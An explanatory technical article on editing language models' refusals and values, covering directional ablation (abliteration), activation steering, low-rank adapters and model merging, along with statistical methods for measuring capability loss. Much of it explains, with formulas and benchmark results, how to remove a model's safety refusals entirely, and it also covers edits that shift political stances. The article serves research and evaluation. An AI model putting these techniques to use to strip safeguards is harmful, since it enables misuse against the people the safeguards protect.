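# Techniques for editing a language model's refusals or values while limiting capability loss

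## What it means to edit a model's refusals or values

Editing a language model means changing part of a trained model's behaviour without retraining it from scratch. Some edits change the model's refusals, the responses in which it declines a request. A false refusal declines a harmless request. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". A value edit deliberately changes the stances, priorities or leanings that the model expresses. Editors usually want everything else to stay the same, including the model's mathematics, coding and recall of facts, but this is hard to guarantee because the same parameters produce all of these behaviours.

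### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are the numbers set during training, usually billions of them, arranged in matrices. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights and a particular input, with a separate vector for each token at each layer. An editor can change the weights once, and the change will persist across requests, or alter the activations every time the model runs.

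Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector that runs through the stack the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Each part reads the stream x, computes f(x) and adds it back, so the stream becomes x + f(x). What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

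Because the stream is a running sum, we can talk about directions in it. A direction is a fixed pattern of values across the vector, and a single number measures how much of an activation lies along it. An editor can raise that number, set it to zero, or change the weights so that no layer can write along the direction.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, which is few for the amount of information it carries. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a fifty-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Layers can keep different information separate by writing it to different subspaces, but with so few dimensions, some of it will probably share a subspace.

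### How a model acquires refusals and values

Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents continue, which gives it most of its abilities. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page containing the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. To predict the rest accurately, a model must have learned multiplication. Post-training then adjusts the model's weights using dialogues between a user and an assistant, to bring the assistant's answers closer to what the developer prefers.

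Models mostly learn refusals in this second phase. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) outlines the usual sequence. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and trains the model to imitate written answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may follow. In this method, a second model learns to score answers from people's comparisons, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

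Expressed values come from the same stages, often without anyone choosing them. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study that followed models through post-training, traced their stances chiefly to supervised fine-tuning. Preference training on widely used datasets then changed little, which the study attributes to the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets expressing similar values. When the paired answers were built to differ sharply in values, preference training could override the earlier stances. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models on survey answers that favoured one demographic group. The models' own answers to the questions covered in training were more lopsided than the data.

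The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, it may be possible to change what post-training taught a model without affecting its abilities. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable by using the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a target score on a task. Programs using pretrained weights could achieve strong scores in mathematics, translation and instruction following, but doing so could require megabytes or gigabytes of code. Post-training reduced the program length needed by several orders of magnitude.

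Adding refusals can take similarly little data and compute. *R1-ACT* (2025) reports a method for making reasoning models safer that uses 1,000 training examples and, for a model of 8 billion parameters, 90 minutes on one graphics processor. But a change that takes little information to describe may still affect much of the model. Some evidence also suggests that post-training changes more than format. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in some models the information available at the point of answering declined after post-training, even though the model's internal representation of the text fitted the hypothesis.

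### Who edits finished models, and why

Developers edit their own models before release and between versions. Outsiders can do the same to any open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and some companies sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep private. Rewriting a system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation, differs from editing the model. Fortune (2025) described how xAI quickly changed the political behaviour of its chatbot Grok by rewriting its system prompt, without a full update of the model.

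Regulation is one reason to add refusals. Chinese regulators require domestic models to reflect "socialist values", and in September 2025 Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which it built with Zhejiang University from the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* describes building a bilingual set of safety examples, fine-tuning on it, applying reinforcement learning, and then testing both safety and general performance. According to Huawei figures reported by Reuters, the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" at blocking common harmful content and politically sensitive topics, but only 40 percent successful when users disguised the request through role-play or coded text. Huawei put the performance loss at under 1 percent.

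Other editors want to reduce only mistaken refusals. *EmoRSS* (2026) deals with harmless requests that a model refuses because of their emotional wording. It reports that pushing the activations away from refusal reduced these false refusals, but that stronger pushes made the model comply more often with harmful requests.

Some users want to remove all of a model's refusals. Young says refusals obstruct legitimate research, citing security testing and the simulation of human behaviour, but acknowledges that removing them also helps people misuse the model. Across the tools and models for which Young had benchmark scores, the effect of removing refusals on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics problems, ranged from a gain of 1.51 percentage points in accuracy to a loss of 18.81. Because the results vary so widely, an estimate of the capability loss is of little use unless it specifies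 the method and the model.

Political leaning is the most contested target. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the four models it examined leaned left before any edit. The Trump administration has campaigned against what it calls "woke AI". Fortune (2025) reported that, against this background, Anthropic described how it trains its Claude models for "political even-handedness", which means treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and quality of analysis.

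### Capability cost and off-target effects

Capability cost is the loss in abilities that the edit was not meant to change, measured in percentage points against the unedited model. For example, *COSMO-RL* (2025), a safety-training method, cut a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model's harmful responses on the HarmBench test from 21.8% to 0.5%. The capability cost was 1.0 point on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where accuracy fell from 59.1% to 58.1%, and 1.4 points on the mathematics test Math-500, where it fell from 93.2% to 91.8%. When the purpose of the training is safety, researchers also call this cost the safety tax or alignment tax.

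An off-target effect is any unintended change in behaviour, and ability tests may miss it. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such effects in two models from which one editor had removed refusals. The original and edited versions of each model predicted week by week whether 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall, a task the originals never refused. The edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen. Both edited models still followed the format instructions almost perfectly, so a test of instruction following would have revealed little of this change. The evidence covers only two models and one editor's work, but it shows that an edit can largely preserve a measured ability and still change behaviour unrelated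 to refusal.

### Crude and careful edits

A layer multiplies an activation x by a weight matrix W. If an edit adds ΔW to the matrix, the layer computes Wx + ΔWx, so the edit changes the layer's output by ΔWx. The editor wants ΔWx to be large for inputs where the behaviour should change and close to zero for all others.

A crude edit does little to limit its effects to the intended behavior. One example is full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, on data that all teaches the same behavior. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, examined a 14-billion-parameter model after full fine-tuning on refusals. They measured the stable rank of the weight changes, roughly the number of directions in which a matrix has changed appreciably, and found values of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Another example is steering every input with the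 same vector at the same strength, whether or not the request is harmful.

A careful edit limits the change in at least one way. It may restrict the direction of the change. For example, *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) adjusts the direction it removes to make it orthogonal to (share no component with) directions that represent protected abilities, and describes this as cleaning up an impure vector. An edit may also restrict the rank, which is the number of independent directions in which a matrix can change. Other edits act only on certain inputs or make a smaller change.

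The labels describe the method rather than the result, and an edit can be careful in one respect and crude in another. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers to economics questions, all written in dry academic prose. The model moved rightward on unrelated topics such as criminal justice, while its GSM8K accuracy stayed within one point of the original. The same effect appeared in a Gemma model they trained with low-rank adapters, so limiting the rank did not make up for one-sided data.

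Five techniques offer ways to limit capability loss. Directional ablation, also known as abliteration, changes the weights so that the model can no longer write along a chosen direction in its activations. This is usually the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. Some editors then train the model a little more to repair the damage. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds or removes a vector in the activations while the model runs. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifted models' political answers this way, by altering the outputs of selected attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention component).

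A null-space constraint requires an edit to leave a layer's output unchanged on a chosen sample of protected inputs. In the notation above, ΔWx must be zero for every activation x in the sample. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a trained weight change written as the product of two thin matrices, so that ΔW = BA up to a scaling factor. If B has r columns, the change has rank at most r, however long the training lasts. Model merging combines the weights of two or more versions of one model, for example by averaging. An editor may average an edited model with the original in the hope that this restores lost abilities more than it weakens the edit.

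### Separable or entangled

Whether careful editing can limit capability loss depends on the model's internal structure, about which there are two rival hypotheses. The separability hypothesis is that refusals and values occupy a small part of the model that other abilities do not use, so a precise enough edit causes almost no capability loss. The entanglement hypothesis is that they rely on some of the same parts of the model as other abilities, so any edit strong enough to work will affect those abilities too.

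Some results suggest that refusal can be edited separately from a model's capabilities. Earlier work found that removing a single direction can disable refusal in many chat models, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman used rank-1 adapters to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests with little loss of reasoning ability. They argue that full fine-tuning causes a larger loss because it changes the weights in many directions the task doesn't require.

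Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate part of the weights that governs safety and did not find one. In five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the weights before safety or alignment training from the weights after it, and extracted the directions of greatest change. They then fine-tuned the trained models further, on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay in those directions. This made both the mathematics training and the harmful training more effective than keeping random directions did. In another experiment, they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and deleted the extracted directions from the resulting update. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced mathematical accuracy, and did so faster than deleting random directions.

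These findings conflict less than they seem to. A direction can be enough to switch refusal off even if other behaviours also depend on it, but for the edit to lose almost no capability, the direction must also be specific to refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested whether one can filter later training through a subspace, which is harder than switching off one behaviour. Refusal may not depend on a single mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several geometrically distinct refusal directions, though steering along any of them had broadly similar effects. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that the written reasoning carries part of the refusal and partly resists changes to the activations alone.

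Side effects like those Fafuła measured are consistent with entanglement but do not establish it, because the direction the editor removed may have been a poor estimate that mixed in other traits. A cleaner estimate would then do less damage. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing edits that change the target behaviour by the same amount, since an edit can seem less damaging merely because it achieved less. If the behaviours are separable, the damage at a given effect should keep falling towards zero as the edit becomes more precise, whereas if they are entangled, it should level off above zero. That minimum could be near zero for mathematics and well above it for optimism or political opinion, so the answer may differ between protected behaviours.

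## Setting a capability budget and measuring the cost

To find out whether the damage from an edit falls towards zero or levels off above it, an editor has to measure small losses accurately and set the rules before seeing the results. Someone who tries twenty versions of an edit and reports the smallest loss will usually understate it, because part of that version's advantage was luck.

### The order of the test

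The editor first records the unedited model's score on every test as a baseline, under the same conditions in which the edited model will run. Compression is an easy condition to overlook. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) stored the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in 4 bits each instead of 16, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5% before any edit. Anyone comparing a compressed edited model with an uncompressed original would wrongly attribute that 18-point drop to the edit. Running the unedited model twice also helps, since any difference between the runs must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind.

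Next the editor sets the target change, such as cutting false refusals from 30% to 10% of a set of harmless requests. They also set the capability budget, which is the largest capability loss they will accept. The budget needs a rule for uncertainty, because the true loss may be 3 points when the measured loss is 1. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set budgets of 1, 3 and 5 points and accepted an edit only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the loss stayed within the budget on every protected test.

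The editor then tunes the edit on one part of the data, choosing settings such as its layer and strength, freezes it, and tests it once on the held-out part. A failure on that test is final, because adjusting the edit in response would turn the held-out questions into tuning data.

The last step is to test abilities that played no part in the tuning. In Raj's experiments, edits chosen under a 3-point budget on three multiple-choice tests lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average on GSM8K, which was not part of that budget. This step should also include tests of behaviour, since Fafuła's edited models kept following format instructions while their share forecasts shifted.

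### Matching the effect

An edit that changes nothing costs nothing, so the editor compares losses only after adjusting both edits to produce the same change in the target behaviour. Suppose an edit has an adjustable strength α. Let E(α) be the measured effect on the target behaviour and C(α) the score on an ability test. The editor picks a target effect E*, finds the strength α* at which E(α*) = E*, and calculates

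cost at matched effect = C(0) − C(α*).

Bhandari and Wade used this formula to compare activation steering in compressed and uncompressed models. It works for any edit with adjustable strength, such as the scaling factor of a low-rank adapter or the share of the original model in a merge. Two methods will usually need different values of α to reach E*, which doesn't matter because α isn't comparable across methods. The strength of the edit in a finished, downloaded model is fixed, but the editor can still tune another edit to match its effect.

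The target effect, E*, has to lie in a range where the model still works. Bhandari and Wade originally set E* as a fraction of the largest change they observed. This worked for steering sentiment, but when they steered the length of the model's reasoning, strong settings made the models stop immediately with empty output or run on to the token limit. In three of the four models, these failures were counted as the largest effect. The measured capability loss averaged 52.9 points where at least 30% of outputs near the matching point had failed, compared with 8.0 points where fewer than 5% had. They fixed the rule by excluding any strength at which more than 10% of outputs failed. The same mistake is possible with refusal edits, because a model that produces only gibberish also stops refusing.

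### Scoring refusals

Matching two edits also requires a reliable count of refusals, which evaluators commonly get in one of three ways. Keyword matching, which takes the least compute, searches each response for phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones with indirect wording, but 93.0% of the responses it flagged were refusals. Keyword matching can also count answers as refusals, because a model may answer a request and add a disclaimer that contains one of the phrases.

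A classifier is a model trained to label responses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that the classifier WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. The hard cases were partially compliant responses, which WildGuard labeled "refusal" and human annotators disagreed about among themselves. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) notes that developers train these classifiers on generic data, so the classifiers may not recognize how a particular application declines requests.

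The third option is a model judge, a general-purpose language model with written instructions for labelling. A judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) matched the human labels on 95 of 100 responses. A judge's reliability depends on the question, though. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a judge agreed closely with two reviewers on whether a response helped, deflected or refused, but found harm more often than they did. The measured refusal rate also depends on how the instructions classify debatable cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), for example, counts a response as a refusal if it deflects without giving any content, or if it answers a harmful request but leaves out the usable details. It treats a request for clarification as ambiguous.

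Refusals are harder to score in edited models than in the originals. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) scored 42 edited models with both a keyword search and the WildGuard classifier. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 on the original models and 0.39 on the edited ones. When the keyword search covered only the first 100 tokens, the two methods gave nearly the same average refusal rate across the models, but their rates for an individual model differed by an average of 7.0 points, in either direction. Two edits with the same refusal rate by keyword search may therefore differ by several points when scored with WildGuard. Young had no human labels for these models, so it isn't clear which method was more accurate.

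### The standard ability tests

GSM8K has 1,319 test math problems, for which the model writes out a solution and a program checks the final number. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. ARC-Challenge covers school science. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) collects varied reasoning tasks, and IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer falsely.

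Evaluators often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options, without having it generate any text. This is quick but can miss damage. Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token position at each step. Scoring an MMLU question this way takes one step, so they intervened only once per question, and accuracy stayed flat however hard they steered. When they steered every position instead, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to GSM8K, where the model has to generate a full solution.

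Written answers bring a different problem, because a program has to find the answer in the text. Bhandari and Wade found that their program had misread some answers, and correcting this changed the score of 1,644 items. In Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, a community test of 23 modified versions of a small Google model, one version scored 60.4% on GSM8K when the answer had to be in the prescribed format and 81.0% when the program accepted the last number in the response. Compared with the original model, it lost about 27 points under the strict rule and about 7 under the lenient one, so most of the apparent loss was in formatting.

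### How small a loss a test can detect

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 70% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,319) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points. If we treat two models' scores as independent, the interval for their difference is about ±3.5 points, so a loss of 1 or 2 points can't be distinguished from sampling noise.

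The scores are not independent, though, because both models answer the same questions and mostly get the same ones right. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a more sensitive test. Let b be the number of questions that only the original model answers correctly, and c the number that only the edited model does. The measured loss is (b − c)/n. If the edit did no real damage, each changed answer is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the standard error of the measured loss is √(f/n), where f = (b + c)/n is the share of answers that changed between right and wrong.

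Suppose 10% of answers change, which Kübler and colleagues treat as typical for compressed models. On GSM8K that is about 132 answers. If 73 of them are losses and 59 are gains, the measured loss is 1.1 points, but a split at least this bad would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The 95% interval is ±1.7 points, half the width of the unpaired one. To narrow it to ±1 point, the editor needs

n = 0.10 × (1.96/0.01)² ≈ 3,800 questions,

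compared with about 16,000 without pairing. Even then, an edit that truly costs 1 point would show a statistically significant loss only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 7,800 questions.

No single common test of mathematics or coding is that large, but an editor can pool several. Kübler and colleagues pooled six tests, with 25,282 questions in all, and could attribute a drop of 0.79 points to real damage. Having the model answer each question several times also reduces noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Questions that share a passage or are translations of one another provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions, and ignoring this can make the calculated standard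 error a third of what it should be.

A model's answers can change without its accuracy falling, so the number of changed answers is not enough to measure damage. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression often moved accuracy by less than 2 points while changing many individual answers, and argued that accuracy alone hides these changes. But Kübler and colleagues saw 1.3% of answers change when they ran the same model again. They also compared two compressed versions that had each changed about 9% of answers, and only one had lost accuracy.

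To show that a capability loss is negligible, the editor needs the whole confidence interval to lie inside a margin chosen in advance; failing to detect a loss is not enough. Bhandari and Wade chose a margin of 3 points but had only 200 GSM8K questions per condition. With 10% of answers changing, a 90% interval on 200 questions is about ±3.7 points, so even a measured loss of zero would not have shown that the loss was within the margin. They had expected this and planned to combine results across models.

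### KL divergence and what it misses

Editors often want a quick signal while tuning, before they run any ability test, and the usual choice is KL divergence. It measures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. If the original gives token v the probability P(v) and the edited model gives it Q(v), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)),

with the sum running over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the original gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and the edited model gives 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037, using natural logarithms.

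Editing tools commonly calculate this for only the first token of the response and average it over about a hundred harmless prompts. The results vary a lot between models. In an earlier comparison of editing tools, Young used one tool on eight models and got values from 0.043 to 1.646.

First-token KL measures only the first term of the divergence over a whole response, which *Sparse but Critical* (2026) expresses as the sum of the expected divergences at each token. It may therefore miss the damage when an edited model starts normally but fails to finish a long chain of reasoning. It also doesn't distinguish improvements from damage, and harmless chat prompts may not test the abilities that the edit damaged.

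Young tested both versions of the measure on 56 edited models. First-token KL divergence had essentially no correlation with the change in average capability (−0.03). Divergence averaged over whole responses had a moderate correlation (−0.48), with larger divergence accompanying larger losses. The comparison is a little unfair to the first-token measure because Young had selected the edits to keep it at or below 0.1, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see. But a low first-token value doesn't guarantee a small capability loss, since one edit selected under that limit cut a model's HumanEval score by 53.0 points.

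### Twelve edited versions of one model

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a community test published in August 2026, shows how these measures behave together. It compares twelve modified versions of a Google model that reasons before it answers. Ten are abliterations and two are low-rank adapters. The tester ran the same tests on every version, mostly once each, on one graphics card. The versions changed refusals by different amounts, so their capability losses can't settle which technique is better.

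The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points, except for empty answers, which are shown as a share of all GSM8K problems. The model has 666 weight tensors (the arrays that hold its weights), and a rank-1 edit changes each edited tensor along a single direction.

| Type of edit | First-token KL | GSM8K, headline | Empty answers | GSM8K, answered only | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
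| None (original scores) | – | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% | 50.0% |
| Rank-2 adapter, narrow target | 0.049 | −0.8 | 8.6% | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Rank-1, 56 tensors | 0.064 | −0.7 | 8.0% | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Rank-1, 66 tensors | 0.087 | −0.6 | 8.6% | +0.4 | −2.0 |
| Rank-1, 58 tensors | 0.090 | −0.9 | 7.7% | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Rank-2 adapter, broad target | 0.150 | −0.5 | 8.3% | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Rank-1, 16 tensors | 0.181 | +1.1 | 8.3% | +1.9 | −6.2 |
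| Several directions, 60 tensors | 0.193 | −1.4 | 8.3% | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Null-space constraint, 329 tensors | 0.242 | −10.5 | 19.6% | +0.2 | −4.9 |
| Several directions, 86 tensors | 0.282 | +1.4 | 6.9% | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| Several directions, 144 tensors | 0.532 | −13.9 | 21.2% | −2.2 | −10.8 |
| Rank-1, 12 tensors | 0.843 | −15.1 | 24.0% | −0.7 | −5.6 |
| Broad edit, method undisclosed, 620 tensors | 2.279 | −28.8 | 38.2% | −2.7 | −22.4 |

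An empty answer means that the model went round in circles in its reasoning until it reached the token limit, which cut it off before it gave an answer. The headline score counts these as wrong, while the answered-only score leaves them out, so

headline = (1 − share empty) × answered-only.

For the rank-1 edit of 12 tensors, that is 0.76 × 88.0% = 66.9%. Nearly all of its 15-point headline loss comes from the extra empty answers. Abliterlitics concludes that the model's mathematical ability is intact but that the model has become less stable.

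That conclusion goes further than the figures support. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) argues that an unfinished response is a third kind of outcome, because no one knows how it would have ended. In one example, a model tried the same number-theory problem three times and was right after 1,478 tokens, wrong after 3,032, and still working when it reached the limit of 4,096. Accuracy among finished answers is therefore measured on a set of problems that changes with the token limit and the model. Here the original finished 1,219 problems and the 12-tensor edit finished 1,002. If the edited model tended to get stuck on the harder ones, its accuracy among finished answers overstates its performance. Depending on how the other 317 would have ended, its accuracy without a limit could be anywhere from 66.9% to 90.9%. Comparing the two models on problems that both finished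 would be fairer, but a user still gets about 200 fewer correct answers from the edited model.

The test itself can also cause empty answers. In a first attempt, Abliterlitics put worked examples in the prompt, and 92% of responses were empty. The examples had sent the model into loops of reformatting, and a stop rule cut off its reasoning. The baseline run exposes this kind of fault because it affects the original model too.

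The answered-only changes, from −2.7 to +1.9 points, are all within the noise if we treat the scores as independent. The four large headline losses are well outside it. Outside mathematics, all twelve versions lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, by 1.6 to 17.2 points. The 86-tensor edit did slightly better than the original on GSM8K but lost 16.9 points on a test of recognising sarcasm.

First-token KL correlated only loosely with the size of the loss. In Abliterlitics' figures, the rank correlation was about 0.7 for MMLU-Pro, 0.5 for headline GSM8K and 0.3 for answered-only GSM8K, though these estimates are rough because there were only twelve versions. The three versions with KL above 0.5 all had serious losses, and the four below 0.1 lost at most 2 points on MMLU-Pro and less than 1 on GSM8K. Between those values, KL predicted the loss poorly. The version at 0.242 lost 10.5 points on headline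 GSM8K, while the one at 0.282 gained 1.4. Mean KL also hides how unevenly an edit can affect different prompts. For the 12-tensor edit, the mean was 0.843 but the median was only 0.084, so a small number of prompts accounted for most of the change.

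## Removing a direction from the weights and repairing the model

In its simplest form, directional ablation is only a rank-1 edit, but the five rank-1 versions in Abliterlitics' Gemma comparison ranged from a gain of 1.1 points on headline GSM8K to a loss of 15.1. Capability loss depends much more on which direction the edit removes, and on what else the model represents along that direction, than on the edit's rank.

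### How directional ablation works

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests and recorded the residual-stream activations at the end of each request. Let μ be the average activation over the harmful requests and ν the average over the harmless ones. Dividing the difference of means, μ − ν, by its length gives a direction r of length 1. Each layer and token position gives its own candidate for r, and the researchers kept the one that best removed refusals when they deleted it and caused refusals when they added it, while otherwise changing the model's output little.

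The number rᵀx measures how much of an activation x lies along r, and subtracting r(rᵀx) removes that part. An editor can do this to every activation while the model runs, or get the same result by changing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W' = W − α r rᵀ W.

With α = 1, the new matrix's output has no component along r, whatever the input. A smaller α leaves a fraction 1 − α of the original component.

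Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and W's output is (2, 1). The output's component along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so full ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Suppose also that two abilities depend on this output. The first uses the component along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r, so the edit leaves that component at 1.0. The second uses the component along (1, 0), which falls from 2 to 0.8.

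In general, the value that an ability reads along a unit vector a falls by

α (a·r)(r·x),

where x is the original output. The first bracket is the overlap between the ability and the removed direction, and the second is the amount of x along that direction. In the example, the fall is 1 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. It would be zero if the ability didn't overlap with r, or if ordinary requests produced no activation along r. The formula covers only the immediate effect, because later layers respond to the change in ways that are harder to predict.

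Two unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically overlap by only about 1/64, so removing a random direction should do very little. A large capability loss from removing r suggests that refusal and the damaged ability are related.

### What the edit cost in the first tests

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how full ablation changed the scores of the largest model in each family, in percentage points.

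| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three tests, gains were about as common as losses. Every edited model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B scored within the 99% confidence intervals of its original on all the tests. At 70% accuracy on GSM8K, that interval is about ±3.3 points, so the results rule out large losses but not losses of a point or two.

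TruthfulQA scores fell in every model after ablation. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark's questions, on subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to the ones models refuse. An experiment by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, supports this. When they added a Llama 2 model's refusal direction, its score on a version of TruthfulQA with written answers rose from 45.3 to as much as 64.6, while its accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge fell. TruthfulQA favoured the more cautious answers, so at least part of the drop after ablation may be lost caution rather than lost knowledge. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the drop as small but consistently replicated, and argues that the usual KL check can't detect it.

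Later studies repeated the main result and compared it with removing a random direction. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), removing the refusal direction from four models cut the share of requests they refused from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) used the same control to test how the edit affected ability, with 1,000 MMLU questions and six models of 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Five of the models stayed within a point of their original scores under both edits. For the sixth, Qwen3-32B, removing the refusal direction lowered the score by 2.1 points, while removing a random direction raised it by 0.1.

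Losses are larger on tests that need long reasoning than on MMLU, which needs only a one-letter answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) ablated the refusal direction in four reasoning models and tested them on competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond and a set of hard reasoning puzzles. Ten of the twelve scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. Some of these falls are probably noise, since the mathematics test has only 30 problems. But if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more would fall only about 2% of the time. The study concludes that the refusal direction and general ability are partly entangled.

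*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports capability loss despite a low KL divergence. One ablated model had a KL of only 0.10 on the tuning prompts but lost an average of 12.3% of its original score across general tasks and 27.8% on GPQA Diamond. These losses are relative, so a 27.8% loss would take a model from 60% accuracy to about 43%. The paper suggests that the KL may not have revealed the damage because the tuning prompts were too unlike the test tasks.

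### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof. They said their method for finding the direction was probably not the best one, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

Later research supports both cautions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the findings. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient-based methods to search for refusal directions and found cones, which are families of directions that can all control refusal. Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the request and a refusal direction from the tokens that follow it, and showed that the two work separately, so a model may comply with a request that it still represents as harmful.

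A difference of means between harmful and harmless requests can mix these two signals. If it does, ablation removes some of the model's ability to recognize harm along with its refusals. Other tasks, such as warning a user about a scam, may depend on that ability. This could explain some off-target effects, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest. After the researchers ablated a direction, several components of refusal remained. They attribute this to a core that all the kinds share and to features specific to each kind that affect how the model words its refusal.

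Some editors respond by removing several directions. If these are at right angles, the loss to an ability is the sum of the terms α(a·r)(r·x), one for each direction, so each added direction could overlap with something useful. The benefit is also uncertain. Young's 2026 study of 42 edited models reviews work in which removing several directions did better than removing one, but concludes that even if refusal has several dimensions, an editor does not necessarily need to remove them all.

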